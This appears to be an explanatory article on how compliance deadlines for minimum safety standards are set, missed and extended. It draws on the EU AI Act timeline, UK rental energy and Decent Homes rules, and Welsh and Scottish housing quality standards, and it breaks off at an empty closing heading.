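# Compliance deadlines for minimum safety standards: how fixed dates are set, met, missed and extended, and what this suggests for AI developers

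## What a compliance deadline is and which dates a rule contains

A compliance deadline is the date from which the people or firms covered by a rule must meet its standard. Governments set these deadlines in safety rules that require time-consuming work, such as strengthening a hospital against earthquakes or building security into software. The standard is usually a minimum that every covered building, product or firm must reach, so a landlord with nine safe buildings and one unsafe one is still in breach.

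Most rules of any size contain several dates, which people often confuse. Suppose a country has 1,000 old apartment blocks, and its parliament wants a linked fire alarm on every floor of each.

- On 1 March 2027 parliament passes the law. This is its adoption.
- On 1 April 2027 the law enters into force. Entry into force is the day a rule becomes law, and on that day no owner needs to have fitted anything.
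- 1 April 2032 is the compliance date, the day from which every covered block must have its alarm. (EU law calls this the date of application.)
- 1 October 2032 is the enforcement date, from which inspectors may fine an owner. An owner with no alarm in July 2032 is breaking the law, but nobody can penalise her for it yet.

The law also lets owners of 200 blocks keep their existing alarms, which meet an older standard, until they wear out. This is a legacy provision, a rule that exempts, or gives more time to, things built or put on sale before the compliance date. The other 800 blocks need work.

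The five years between entry into force and the compliance date are for preparation. Lawyers call such a gap *vacatio legis*. *What is the difference between 'entry into force' and 'date of applicability'*, a note from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that nobody can enforce the new obligations or enjoy the new rights before the date of application. A national authority may print certificates under the new rules early, but the certificates take effect only on that date.

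American regulators use "effective date" for what Europeans call entry into force, and readers can mistake it for the day the duties begin. CFPB's *§ 1041.15 Effective and compliance dates* (2019), part of the US consumer finance regulator's rule on payday and similar loans, gave an effective date of 16 January 2018. Lenders had to comply with some sections from 19 August 2019 and with others from 19 November 2020. The rule also set 16 April 2018 as the last day to apply for preliminary approval under a registration scheme.

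A regulator can usually enforce a rule from its compliance date. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is an exception for one group of firms. It bans some practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can be used for many tasks. The act binds the firms that supply AI systems (providers), the organisations that use them (deployers), and importers and distributors. The law firm Cooley describes its reach as global because providers outside the EU must also comply if they sell there.

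EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates the act to 13 June 2024 and its publication to 12 July; it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with 2 August 2026 as the general compliance date and other dates for particular parts. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, while enforcement of the act began on 2 August 2026. So for a year the developers of those models had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. (The same page has the high-risk duties "enter into force" in December 2027, more than three years after the act did. The Commission means the compliance date. Even officials slip on this.)

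### Deadlines on the regulator

So far every date has applied to the owners of the blocks. In practice, the fire-alarm law would also set deadlines for the ministry to write the technical specification, publish guidance and appoint inspectors. Missing a deadline on the regulator has quite different consequences from missing one on a regulated party.

Suppose the ministry must publish its specification by 1 April 2028, four years before the compliance date, and the country's installers can fit alarms in at most 200 blocks a year. That leaves just enough time to fit all 800 blocks. If the ministry publishes two years late, on 1 April 2030, and the compliance date stays the same, installers can fit only 400 blocks in time. The other 400 will be in breach even if their owners wanted to comply, because the owners could not know which alarm to buy until 2030.

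Gersen and O'Connell pointed out in *Deadlines In Administrative Law* (2008) that legal scholars had written at length about controlling regulators through appointments, procedures and funding, but had been slow to study timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) sets out what the US Congress can do about a slow agency. Congress can set no date, in which case the agency must act "within a reasonable time" and courts rarely intervene. It can state a non-binding time frame. Or it can set a statutory deadline, which makes it much easier for someone to sue and obtain an order to act, although the court cannot dictate the content of the resulting rule.

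Statutory deadlines on regulators have only a modest effect. The Congressional Research Service cites several studies in which agencies missed them much more often than they met them, and puts the average time saved at a few months. The R Street Institute's *Study: Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines half the time* reports Scott Atherley's count of more than 1,400 missed deadlines between 1995 and 2014, and his estimate that agencies met fewer than half. It is therefore risky to plan a compliance date on the assumption that the regulator will be on time.

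Congress has a harsher tool, the "hammer provision", which sets in advance what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the agency had not regulated them in time. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the agency's proposed rules would become final. The Congressional Research Service treats both as penalties on the agency, and finds that hammers speed agencies up, at some risk of hasty rules. The effects on firms would be very different, because a waste company would lose a disposal method when the agency was late, while a food company would at least have rules to follow.

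Another remedy is to start the compliance period only when the regulator has finished its own work. NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10*, from the US nuclear regulator, notes that most final rules take effect 30 days after publication, but it lists separately the rules that take effect after an indeterminate period, for instance once the regulator has issued guidance. Some duties in an EU regulation on energy markets apply only from the day the Commission's own detailed rules enter into force, according to Better Regulation's *Article 3 Entry into force and application* (2024). If the fire-alarm law gave owners four years from publication of the specification, the ministry's two-year delay would not shorten their preparation time. However, owners could not budget for a fixed date, and if the ministry never published the specification, they would never have to comply.

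### Existing stock and new products

The fire-alarm law covers a stock, meaning things that already exist and are in use. Homes and hospitals are the usual examples. Other rules cover a flow, meaning new products that come onto the market from a given date. A deadline worded "must comply by 1 April 2032" requires very different things in the two cases.

When a rule covers existing stock, the date forces a retrofit. Someone has to open up ceilings, run cables through a building not designed for them, and move tenants or patients out of the way. The owner pays for all this and still has the same number of flats to let. The regulator's last resort is also awkward, because closing a block that fails the standard leaves its tenants without homes.

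When a rule covers a flow of new products, the date can act as a condition of sale. The European Commission's *What to consider when legislation has been revised*, on energy-using products, describes the usual pattern, in which manufacturers may keep placing products that follow the old rules on the market until the transition period ends. The manufacturer changes the design once, before production, and sells the old model until then. The FDA, the US food regulator, set a compliance date of 1 January 2028 for labelling rules issued in 2025 and 2026. It applies to foods that first enter interstate commerce on or after that day, and the lead time lets companies plan to use up labels they have already printed.

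Flow rules cost less per item, but they don't apply to the existing stock. If the invented country builds 20 new blocks a year and demolishes none, a rule for new blocks only would give it 200 safe blocks after ten years, but it would still have the same 1,000 old ones.

For high-risk systems the AI Act is mostly a flow rule, meaning that a provider must meet the requirements before placing the system on the market. The exception is its legacy provision for existing systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, clarifies that this provision depends on when the first unit of a given "type and model" went on sale. A firm that lawfully sold one unit before the compliance date may keep selling that type and model afterwards with no added obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The original act spared existing systems to provide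 legal certainty, allow time to adapt and avoid disrupting the market, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A boiler can keep the same design for a decade, and a provision like this would protect it for that whole time. AI providers tend to revise their products much more often, and any significant design change ends the protection. The provision's value to them therefore depends on which updates regulators consider significant.

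### Four ways to time a duty

Regulators can start a duty in one of four basic ways.

A single date is one compliance date that applies to all covered cases. For example, the FDA set 1 January 2028 as the compliance date for two years' worth of labelling rules.

A phased timetable sets different compliance dates for different groups or duties. Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces the timetable in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software. The chapter on the bodies that will assess products applies from 11 June 2026, manufacturers' reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

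An event trigger starts the duty when something happens to the covered thing, commonly a sale, a new letting or a major alteration. In the invented country, an owner would have to fit the alarm before next letting a flat to a new tenant. This is convenient because the flat is empty and the owner is probably spending money on it anyway. But if a tenant stays for forty years, the flat could go without an alarm for that long. Legislators deal with this by adding a backstop date, from which the duty applies even if the event has not occurred. The AI Act uses both. For high-risk systems already on the market, the trigger is a significant change in design, and those intended for use by public authorities also have a backstop date of 2 August 2030.

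A capability threshold is a measured level of ability in an AI model that triggers a safety requirement, whatever the date. A law might, for example, require stronger security once a model can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack unaided. Housing has no equivalent, because an apartment block does not become more dangerous when its builder learns something new.

### Extensions and exemptions

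A compliance date can also change after the legislature has set it. In the earlier example, 400 blocks will have no alarm on 1 April 2032 because the ministry was late. The government might decide not to fine their owners.

It could grant a blanket extension, which gives everyone a later date regardless of their progress. If the new date is 1 April 2034, an owner who booked an installer in the first week and an owner who never opened the letter both get two more years. The US Department of Health and Human Services did this in 2018 with its revised rules on research involving human subjects. HHS's *Final Rule That Delays Compliance Published in Federal Register* (2018) announced a further six-month delay to the general compliance date. The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties in the same way in 2026, partly because standards and national authorities were late.

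A conditional extension is a later date that the regulator grants case by case to those who meet stated conditions. An owner might have to file a plan with a signed contract and a date for each stage of the work, and lose the extra time if she missed any of those dates. This takes far more administration than a blanket extension, because someone has to read up to 400 plans and then check that owners are following them.

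An exemption is temporary or permanent permission not to meet the standard, given for a stated reason. The government might permanently exempt a block due for demolition in 2033, and its owner would never have to fit an alarm. An owner with an extension still has to do the work, but has more time.

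## How regulators choose the date, and why they choose one date or several

Since 2015 UK ministers have set, dropped and reset the deadlines for an energy standard for privately rented homes in England and Wales. They twice consulted landlords and tenants on raising the standard, so there is a good record of how they chose the dates.

The rule uses energy performance certificates, which grade a home from A (best) to G. From April 2018 a landlord could not start a new tenancy in a home below band E. From April 2020, the backstop date, she could not let such a home at all without an exemption. She had to spend at most £3,500 to reach band E.

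On 30 September 2020 the UK government's *Improving the energy performance of privately rented homes* proposed raising the minimum to band C, with the aim that as many of these homes as possible would reach it by 2030. Ministers preferred the same two steps as before, with a deadline of April 2025 for new tenancies and April 2028 for all tenancies, and a £10,000 limit on spending. They received 729 responses. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, dropped the plan in September 2023, so a landlord who had insulated her flats in 2022 to meet the 2025 deadline had prepared for a rule that did not take effect. The government did not publish an outcome until February 2025.

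Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a higher standard by 2030, and the party won the election. In February 2025 the new ministers proposed a 2028 deadline for new tenancies and a 2030 deadline for all tenancies. In January 2026 they dropped the 2028 deadline and settled on a single date.

| Plan | Minimum | New tenancies | All tenancies | Spending limit per home | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
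| Existing rule | Band E | April 2018 | April 2020 | £3,500 | Applies until the higher standard does |
| 2020 proposal | Band C | April 2025 | April 2028 | £10,000 | Dropped in 2023 |
| 2025 proposal | Band C | 2028 | 2030 | £15,000 | Revised after consultation |
| January 2026 decision | Band C | 1 October 2030 | 1 October 2030 | £10,000 | Regulations planned for 2027 |

### Why 2030, and why only 2030

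The government chose 2030 because it already had a legal target to bring as many fuel-poor homes as is reasonably practicable up to band C by that year. A fuel-poor household is roughly one with a low income and a home that is expensive to heat. Private renters make up 36% of fuel-poor households in England, according to the UK government's *Improving the energy performance of privately rented homes* (2026), which sets out the January decision and the reasons for it. A later date would have left these homes out of the target, so ministers were choosing only what should happen before 2030.

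Of the 1,795 people and organisations that answered the consultation's question on dates, 17% agreed with 2028 and 2030, and 77% disagreed. This result gave less guidance than it might seem to, because those who disagreed wanted opposite things. Most of the complaints that the dates were too soon came from landlords, who mainly suggested an earliest date between 2030 and 2035. Many tenants wanted the final date brought forward into the current parliament. National Energy Action, a fuel poverty charity, accepted the proposed dates but said that ministers must not delay them further, because landlords had known about band C since 2020.

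Very few respondents objected to having two steps. About as many argued the opposite, that the standard should apply only to new tenancies, because the work is easier in an empty home. The 77% therefore does not show support for a single date.

Ministers said that they had to balance preparation time for landlords and contractors against the urgency of fuel poverty. The most convincing part of their explanation is that the certificates are changing. The present headline grade depends on the estimated cost of energy, and the government is replacing it with several separate grades. To comply, a home will need a C for its fabric (walls, loft, windows and so on), plus a C for either its heating system or its "smart readiness", which covers things like solar panels and batteries. In January 2026 the government was still consulting on how to calculate these grades, so nobody knew what a home would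 have to score for a C. Assessors would also need training once the calculation was settled. A landlord facing a 2028 date might have had about a year between learning what the standard was and having to meet it.

This is a good reason for dropping 2028, but not for having a single date, since ministers could have kept two steps and moved them back to 2030 and 2032. The fuel poverty target ruled that out, because it was fixed and the late certificates left almost no room for stages.

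### What ministers conceded instead of time

A government can make a deadline easier to meet by requiring less by that date. UK ministers had proposed that landlords should spend up to £15,000 per home before they could claim an exemption. Only 9% of respondents supported that figure, while 42% wanted to keep the cap at £3,500. The government chose £10,000, less than the £12,500 that the CLA, a group representing rural landowners, had said it would support. The CLA had calculated that the £10,000 proposed in 2020 was worth £12,473 by February 2025.

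Suppose a landlord spends £7,500 on recommended measures and the house is still below the standard. If every remaining measure costs more than the £2,500 left under the £10,000 cap, she can register an exemption and go on letting the house for ten years. For homes worth less than £100,000, the cap is 10% of the value, so the owner of a £70,000 house has to spend no more than £7,000. The government expects an average cost of £5,400 for each home below the standard.

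Owners are also exempt from a measure if the tenant or the planning authority refuses consent, or if they have evidence that it would harm the building or cut its value by 5% or more. New landlords who take over an existing tenancy are exempt for six months. Owners who don't want to insulate solid walls can record that preference without evidence, because bad installations cause damp.

Landlords who start early benefit from two further provisions. Relevant spending from 1 October 2025 counts towards the £10,000, although the regulations do not yet exist. And a home that reaches band C on the present cost-based grade before 1 October 2029 counts as compliant until its ten-year certificate expires or the owner replaces it. A landlord who gets a band C certificate in September 2029 may therefore have no more to do until September 2039, while a neighbour with an identical house who waits until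 the second week of October has to meet the new standard by October 2030.

In the 2025 proposal, this legacy provision covered only certificates from before 2026. Of those who answered that question, 68% supported it, and the landlords' association NRLA said it could encourage early work. Some tenants' groups objected that the old certificates would last too long and that tenants needed a consistent standard. Some councils wanted a firm final deadline. Ministers still extended the cut-off by more than three years, and said they would rely on provisions of this kind, rather than an earlier date for new tenancies, to prompt early action. The "single date" of 1 October 2030 therefore comes with two others, which determine what spending and which certificates count, and the new standard can still take effect nine years later for one tenant than for another in an identical home.

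### The Decent Homes Standard and 2035

A week after the energy decision, the government set a much later deadline, 2035, for social and private landlords in England to meet a broader rule, the new Decent Homes Standard. The existing standard sets the minimum quality for social housing, which councils and housing associations let, mostly at lower rents. The new version will apply to private landlords for the first time. It requires homes to be free of the most dangerous hazards, in reasonable repair, warm, free of damp and equipped with adequate facilities. Enforcement of the new version will also begin in 2035.

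Ministers had offered a choice of 2035 or 2037 as the deadline. According to the UK government's *Consultation on a reformed Decent Homes Standard for social and privately rented homes* (2026), they chose 2035 mainly because landlords had other new duties to meet first, including the energy standards, the Renters' Rights Act, and Awaab's Law, which sets time limits for dealing with damp and other hazards. Ministers also wanted social landlords to have money left for building new homes. Only 24% of the social landlords who answered were confident of doing the work by 2035 or 2037 on their current income forecasts, and half said they could do it only by cutting discretionary spending.

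The government claimed that the responses supported 2035. This is defensible as a description of the compromise, because 2035 was the median of the years respondents named in both sectors, though only 30% chose it for social housing and 28% for private renting. Most of the others wanted either a much earlier date, most often 2027 or 2030, or 2037 or later. The median depends heavily on who took part, and the government heard from 128 private landlords and 31 private tenants. Among the tenants who named a year of their own for private renting, 61% said 2027.

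Ministers also compared the timetable with the first Decent Homes Standard, which they published in 2001 and which social landlords worked towards until 2010. The number of years is similar, and conditions improved a great deal in that decade, but the funding differs. Landlords pointed out in the consultation that the first standard came with grants for the work. The comparison is also of little use for private renting, because the earlier deadline applied to large organisations that planned repairs across thousands of homes, and a landlord doesn't need nine years to repair one flat.

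### The argument for a single date

A single date is easy to remember. The proposal to apply the standard to new tenancies in 2028 and to all others in 2030 would have left a landlord unsure of her deadline, because she could not know when her tenant would leave. Owners of shared houses, where someone moves out every few months, would in effect have had to comply in 2028, while the owner of a similar house let to a settled family would have had until 2030.

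This objection applies to stages triggered by a new tenancy, but not to other kinds. Some respondents suggested raising the minimum one band at a time, so that an owner could read her deadline off her certificate. Others suggested requiring compliance when the existing certificate expires, a date printed on the certificate itself. Either scheme is harder to explain than "1 October 2030", but a landlord would know her deadline.

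Supporters of a single date also say it treats people equally. When new tenancies have an earlier date, tenants who stay put wait longer, through no fault of their own, for a warm home than those who move in next door. But a single date can achieve equality by making everybody wait. If half the homes could be ready in 2028, holding them back doesn't help tenants in the other half. Exemptions and old certificates also make treatment under a single date less equal in practice.

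The argument from planning seems stronger. An owner who knows the whole standard and its final date can do all the work while the scaffolding is up and arrange the finance once. If parts of the standard fall due in different years, she may have to pay for two visits and disturb the tenant twice. However, she can only plan around a date she believes. Landlords who mistakenly planned around April 2025 went to trouble that others avoided by ignoring the date. Whether the government sets one date or several, it gives owners certainty only if it keeps to what it set.

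### The argument for stages

Staged deadlines deliver some of the benefit earlier. In the invented country of the previous section, 800 blocks need fire alarms by 1 April 2032 and installers can manage 200 blocks a year. If parliament had split the blocks into four groups of 200, due in April 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2032, then by the last date the first group's tenants would have had alarms for three years, the second's for two and the third's for one. That adds up to 1,200 block-years of protection that tenants would not get if every owner waited until 2032.

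The stages also spread out the work. If every owner waits until the final year, installers reach only 200 blocks and the other 600 are in breach at the deadline. Respondents to the energy consultation feared this kind of bottleneck. The stages also reveal delays early. If only 120 of the first 200 blocks are ready in April 2029, the ministry learns of the problem with three years left to act.

The case for stages assumes that owners would otherwise leave the work late. If they would spread it out anyway, because contractors charge more in a rush or because roofs wear out at different times, stages add little but paperwork. Much of the disagreement is about whether owners would delay, and the answer differs between landlords. The UK government expects social landlords, which have large portfolios, to use the whole period and improve homes steadily. It says that private landlords should not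 delay, but Wonkhe's *The Decent Homes Standard arrives in… 2035*, a commentary from a higher education website, reports that the government's working assumption is that most of them will do nothing until 2035.

So staged deadlines would probably do the most good in private renting, where they are also hardest to design. A housing association with 9,000 homes can bring 1,000 a year up to standard, but a landlord with one flat can't divide the work this way. To stage the duty across small landlords, a government has to give different owners different dates, and then the complaints about fairness return.

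Splitting the standard into stages avoids this difficulty, because every tenant gets the first part at the same time. The government has done this for energy in social housing. Unless exempt, a social home must reach band C on one of the three new measures by 1 April 2030 and on another by 1 April 2039, according to the government's reply to the Commons Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, published as the committee's *Housing Conditions in the Social Rented Sector* (2026). A private landlord must meet two of the three by October 2030. Within the same few months, ministers rejected stages for private landlords and adopted them for social landlords, who got eight and a half more years to meet the second measure.

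They also considered setting different dates for different parts of the Decent Homes Standard. In that consultation, 53% of respondents wanted some parts to apply early and 35% did not. Private tenants were in favour (74%), while a small majority of private landlords were against. Respondents most often chose the damp and mould requirement for an early date.

Ministers declined. They said the standard was already staged to a degree, because landlords must deal with the most dangerous hazards now and meet the energy requirement from 2030. They also thought a separate early date for damp was disproportionate, because Awaab's Law, the energy standards and new fines would all reduce damp. The point about energy is fair, but the duty on hazards is hard to count as an early stage of the new standard, since it is years old and 10% of privately rented homes still contain a hazard of the most dangerous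 class. Awaab's Law so far covers only social housing, although the government has promised to consult on extending it to private tenants.

### Yearly targets on the way to 2035

A government can get the early warning without giving anyone an earlier deadline. In February 2026, the cross-party Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee called for targets for the percentage of social homes that should reach the new standard in each year before 2035 (*Housing Conditions in the Social Rented Sector*, 2026). Just under 430,000 social homes fail even the old standard, and the MPs feared that without yearly targets too many tenants would stay in poor and unsafe homes for too long.

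They had reason to doubt that landlords would meet the new standard unprompted. Between 2020 and 2024 the share of council homes below the old standard fell from 13.7% to 11.7%, according to ARCH's *Housing Select Committee reports on Housing Conditions in the Social Rented Sector* (2026), a summary by a council housing body. At that pace, the last of these homes would meet the old standard in about 2047, and the new one is stricter in several ways. The National Housing Federation, which represents housing associations, gave a similar warning about the 2030 energy deadline. It told the committee that landlords would have to double their rate of work to bring the remaining 700,000 social homes up to band C in time.

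Yearly percentages of homes that meet the standard can mislead. A landlord who wants a good figure will start with the homes that need only a new extractor fan and leave the tower block with the failing roof until 2034. The percentage then rises fastest during the easiest work, and the tenants in the worst homes may wait the longest. A target that also counted homes with dangerous hazards would partly correct for this.

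The government replied in April and set no targets. It promised a "compact" with landlords' and councils' representatives, and a taskforce to oversee it, and said that the social housing regulator was working out how to check that landlords were preparing. The compact, as printed by the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, centres on commitments to build new homes. The government also defended 2035, saying that landlords need certainty to plan and to spread their costs. That is a reasonable defence of the final date, but it doesn't answer the committee, because a national percentage target for 2029 would not change any landlord's deadline. The committee's chair, Florence Eshalomi, said in a statement carried by Wired-Gov that several areas of the response still needed clearer timelines.

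In March the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, answered a written question about bringing forward the 2035 date for private renting. He referred the questioner to the impact assessment for the reasons behind the date and said that landlords should deal with substandard homes wherever they exist, according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Rented Housing* (2026). In July the committee published a separate report on the sector, asking for incentives for landlords and stronger deterrents against breaches, according to Property Reporter's *MPs urge tougher action on private rented sector standards* (2026).

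The landlords' association, the NRLA, largely agreed. Its *Landlords respond to housing committee report on rental housing standards* supported incentives to meet the standard before 2035 and better enforcement against criminal landlords. Landlords who oppose an earlier deadline can still welcome rewards for complying early, and the government has already built such rewards into the energy rule. For the Decent Homes Standard, it has so far promised guidance and said it will monitor compliance before the deadline.

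## When a minimum standard counts as met

In 2000, the government set a target for every social home in England to meet the first Decent Homes Standard by the end of 2010. Councils and housing associations missed it, but how far they fell short depends on which homes count as failing. Wales and Scotland ran similar programmes, counted differently, and reported very different results.

### The first Decent Homes programme

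*The Decent Homes Programme* (2010), a report by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, lists four criteria that a decent home had to meet. The home had to meet the legal minimum for housing, which from 2006 meant having no serious hazard to health or safety. It also had to be in reasonable repair, have efficient heating and effective insulation, and have reasonably modern facilities. A home failed the last criterion only if it lacked three or more of six things, such as a kitchen no more than 20 years old or a bathroom no more than 30 years old, so a flat with a very old kitchen and a very old bathroom could still pass.

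In April 2001, about 1.6 million social homes, 39% of the total, failed the standard. Councils managed 1.2 million of them and housing associations the other 400,000.

Housing associations had to pay for the work from their own resources and borrowing. The standard was not a legal requirement for them, but most did the work anyway, which the auditors credited to the way the housing regulator supervised them. Councils could use their ordinary repair money, including a new yearly grant called the Major Repairs Allowance, but those that kept managing their homes directly got nothing extra. To get more, a council had to set up a separate company to manage its homes, transfer them to a housing association if tenants agreed in a ballot, or sign a long contract with private firms to refurbish and run them.

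The government attached these conditions because it wanted better housing management as well as better kitchens, but meeting them took up much of the decade. A management company had to earn two stars out of three in an inspection before it received any money, and a third of the companies failed at the first attempt. Companies got their funding an average of 21 months after the start of a bidding round, and the building work then took about five years. Councils had until July 2005 to choose an option, and 41 missed that date. On these averages, a council that chose a management company in July 2005 and could bid at once would have finished around April 2012.

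The government also ran short of money. In one round it expected £1.3 billion in bids and received £1.8 billion, so it asked companies to postpone some work until after 2010. In July 2009 it moved £150 million from the programme to building new homes, and estimated that 10,000 homes would miss the deadline as a result.

In June 2006 ministers lowered their expectations, saying that 95% of social homes would be decent by the end of 2010, and let some landlords agree later dates. By April 2009 landlords reported that almost 86% of homes were decent. That November the department forecast that 92% would be decent by the deadline, leaving 305,000 below the standard. It did not expect the last of these to be decent until 2018–19.

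Most of those involved thought the programme was a success. Councils and their management companies alone fitted 810,000 kitchens and more than 1.1 million central heating systems in seven years. Nearly half of the councils that answered the auditors' survey had thought the 2010 deadline unrealistic, although National Audit Office appendices show that most of the landlords surveyed did not reply.

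The auditors' main criticism was that the department did not know what the money had paid for. It first estimated a cost of £19 billion for council homes, which left out housing associations, inflation, and any home that would drop below the standard during the decade. It later put landlords' total spending at over £37 billion by March 2011, but this included other building work that nobody could separate out. The department replied that separate accounts would have added expense and discouraged landlords from buying work efficiently. That seems fair, because landlords often save money by combining different kinds of work.

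The weak data on the homes themselves is harder to excuse. The department knew how many homes failed at the start and end of each year, but not how many homes landlords had brought up to standard in between. Councils' figures for homes "made decent" even included some that were still below the standard, because the tenant had refused the work or the landlord planned to demolish them.

### Two ways to describe the same result

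In 2001, 61% of the country's social homes met the standard, and the department forecast that 92% would meet it at the end of 2010. Of every 1,000 homes, the number failing would therefore drop from 390 to 80, a reduction of about four fifths.

The 92% is roughly a prospective tenant's chance of getting a decent home. It is a poor measure of how much landlords did, since a country that started at 91% could report the same figure after doing almost nothing. The four-fifths reduction is a better measure of progress, but it doesn't show how many homes still fail. A country that cut its failing share from 10% to 2% would have made the same proportional reduction but would have a quarter as many failing homes.

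Neither figure is enough to tell whether landlords met the deadline. A minimum standard applies to every home, so the target set in 2000 would be missed at 92% and even at 99%. The forecast also fell short of the 95% that ministers had announced in 2006. Whether a particular landlord was late depends on its own homes and its own date. The department expected 2.4% of homes at long-established housing associations to fail at the end of 2010, compared with 13.2% of those run by councils' management companies. An association with 1% of its homes failing and no extension was late, but 38 of the management companies had agreed extensions, so one with 13% failing could be on schedule.

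The government's second target was a percentage from the start. It wanted 70% of vulnerable households (those receiving certain benefits) in private housing to be living in decent homes by 2010. By April 2006 the figure was 68%. Then the stricter test for hazards came in, and the recalculated 2006 figure was 59%. Another 284,000 households now counted as living in homes that failed, though the homes had not changed. In October 2007 the government replaced the target with a general aim to improve, with no percentage and no date.

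### Refusals and demolitions

Some homes are hard to classify even with good records. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 flats on the compliance date. Of these, 900 meet the standard, 40 have tenants who refused the work, 30 are in a block awaiting demolition, and 30 fail because the landlord has not done the work. The landlord's compliance rate is 90% if every substandard flat counts as a failure, and 97% if refusals and demolitions count as passes.

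It would be unreasonable to punish a landlord because an elderly tenant doesn't want builders in her kitchen for a fortnight. But her refusal should excuse the landlord only until she moves out, because the next tenant may want the work done. It should also count for less when other people are at risk, since a tenant who refuses an electrical inspection may endanger the family upstairs. Installing new bathrooms in a block due for demolition next spring would waste money. But demolition plans slip, so this exemption needs an end date. Without one, tenants could spend years in substandard flats that nobody is counting.

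In England, landlords could leave homes where tenants had refused work, and homes due for demolition, out of the number of failing homes they reported. An independent survey of housing conditions included them. The two sources were close in 2005, when landlords reported that 69.5% of social homes were decent and the survey found 70.8%. By 2007 the landlords' figure had risen to 78.2%, while the survey's was still 70.8%. Refusals and demolitions explain part of the difference. According to the National Audit Office, landlords also tended to treat serious hazards as urgent repairs, so they were less likely to record them as failures of the standard. From 2008 the department used only the landlords' figures to monitor progress.

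The survey continued, and in 2010 it found 758,000 social homes below the standard, about 20% of the total, according to UK Housing Review's *English housing conditions*. By this count, the failing share had fallen by about half since 2001, not four fifths. The survey counts homes as failing even where tenants refused the work, which is too harsh on their landlords. But its count differs from the department's forecast by about 450,000 homes, more than one social home in ten. The department would not have seen this gap if it had relied on landlords' returns alone.

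### Acceptable fails in Wales

The Welsh Housing Quality Standard dates from 2002 and originally had a deadline of 2012. A home must meet all 42 elements of the standard. It is stricter than the English standard in several respects. For example, a kitchen must be less than 15 years old or in good condition. Ministers set the date without knowing the condition of the homes, and a survey in 2004 found that 0.8% of them met the standard.

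In 2008 the Welsh Government added a category called the "acceptable fail". A landlord can record one for any element on any of four grounds: the cost of the work, its timing, the resident's choice, or a physical constraint such as a bathroom too small to rearrange. A home whose only failures are acceptable ones counts as compliant.

In the first deadline year for the Welsh Housing Quality Standard, a third of homes were fully compliant and another 9% were compliant with acceptable fails, according to Inside Housing's *Wales fails to hit quality standard target*. Ministers extended the deadline to December 2020, and gave a few landlords a further year because of the pandemic. On 31 December 2020, the compliance rate was 99%, including acceptable fails, according to Welsh Government's *Welsh Housing Quality Standard* statistics for that date. Welsh Government's *Welsh Housing Quality Standard*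 (2023), the final set of figures under the old standard, gives a rate of 100% for March 2023, although only 78% of homes met every element that applied to them.

Acceptable fails account for a good part of the improvement. Welsh Government's *Welsh Housing Quality Standard* (2021), an evaluation by outside researchers, reports that the share of non-compliant homes fell from 58.5% to 6.9% between 2012 and 2019, or by about 52 percentage points. Full compliance rose by 36 points, and acceptable fails made up the other 16. A landlord could move a home from "non-compliant" to "compliant with acceptable fails" without doing any work on it, and the researchers note that some homes were reclassified this way because guidance had become clearer.

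Timing was the most common reason in 2023. Landlords had recorded it for half of the homes with an acceptable fail, or about 26,000 homes. In effect, they were going to do some of the work later, which a deadline is supposed to prevent. There is still a reasonable case for allowing this reason. Kitchens reach 15 years old every week, so a landlord who replaces them street by street will always have some that are slightly overdue. The Welsh Government allowed this reason partly so that landlords would not keep moving in and out of compliance. It would be easier to defend if each case had a latest date for the work.

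Landlords also seem to have recorded acceptable fails mostly for comfort, not safety. In 2019, 9.5% of homes had an acceptable fail for the kitchen, but only 0.2% for smoke detectors. This is reassuring if the records are accurate, but that is hard to know because landlords assessed themselves. In 2014, consultants asked Welsh landlords whether anyone outside had checked their figures, and 11 of those who said yes had used their own staff. A law passed the same year made the standard a legal duty for councils and gave ministers powers to intervene. By 2021, the researchers had found no evidence that ministers had used these powers.

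### Exemptions and abeyances in Scotland

Scotland introduced its standard in 2004, with 55 elements and a deadline of 31 March 2015. It kept difficult cases separate from both passes and failures. An exemption covers a home where the work is technically impossible, legally blocked or disproportionately expensive. An abeyance covers a home where someone prevents the work, such as a tenant who refuses it or an owner in a shared building who will not agree to a secure front door.

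The Scottish Housing Regulator's *2nd National Report on the Scottish Social Housing Charter* (2016) shows that landlords reported about 91% of homes as meeting the standard at the deadline, 1.2% as failing, 3.2% as exempt and 4.6% as in abeyance. The compliance rate is therefore about 99% if exemptions and abeyances count as compliant, and 91% if they don't. The Welsh headline rate alone doesn't allow both calculations, but the fuller Welsh statistics do.

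Separate categories don't help if landlords put homes in the wrong ones or miss defects altogether. The Scottish Government's *Scottish House Condition Survey 2015* estimated from inspections of 659 social homes that 38% of all social homes failed the standard. The estimate made no allowance for exemptions or abeyances, and surveyors could not always tell whether a cavity wall was insulated. If every suitable wall was, the failure rate would be 25%, still far above the 9% of homes that landlords said did not meet the standard, whatever the reason.

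In seven out of ten failing social homes, the surveyors found a problem with only one of the 55 elements, such as unlagged pipes or fewer than six electrical sockets in the kitchen. An all-or-nothing rate can make housing sound worse than it is, because a home one socket short counts as a failure just as a home with no working heating does.

| Country | Deadline | Rate reported by landlords | Treatment of difficult cases | Rate with no allowances |
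|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | December 2010 | 92% (forecast) | Refusals and planned demolitions left out of the failures | 80% (survey, 2010) |
| Scotland | March 2015 | 91% | Exemptions and abeyances shown separately | 62%, or 75% if all suitable cavity walls had insulation (survey, 2015) |
| Wales | 2012, then December 2020 | 99% | Acceptable fails counted as passes | 78% (landlords' figures, March 2023) |

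The table can't be used to rank the three countries, because their standards differ. Wales has the highest rate and the most demanding standard, but quoting its rate without the concessions in the fourth column could mislead.

### After the deadline

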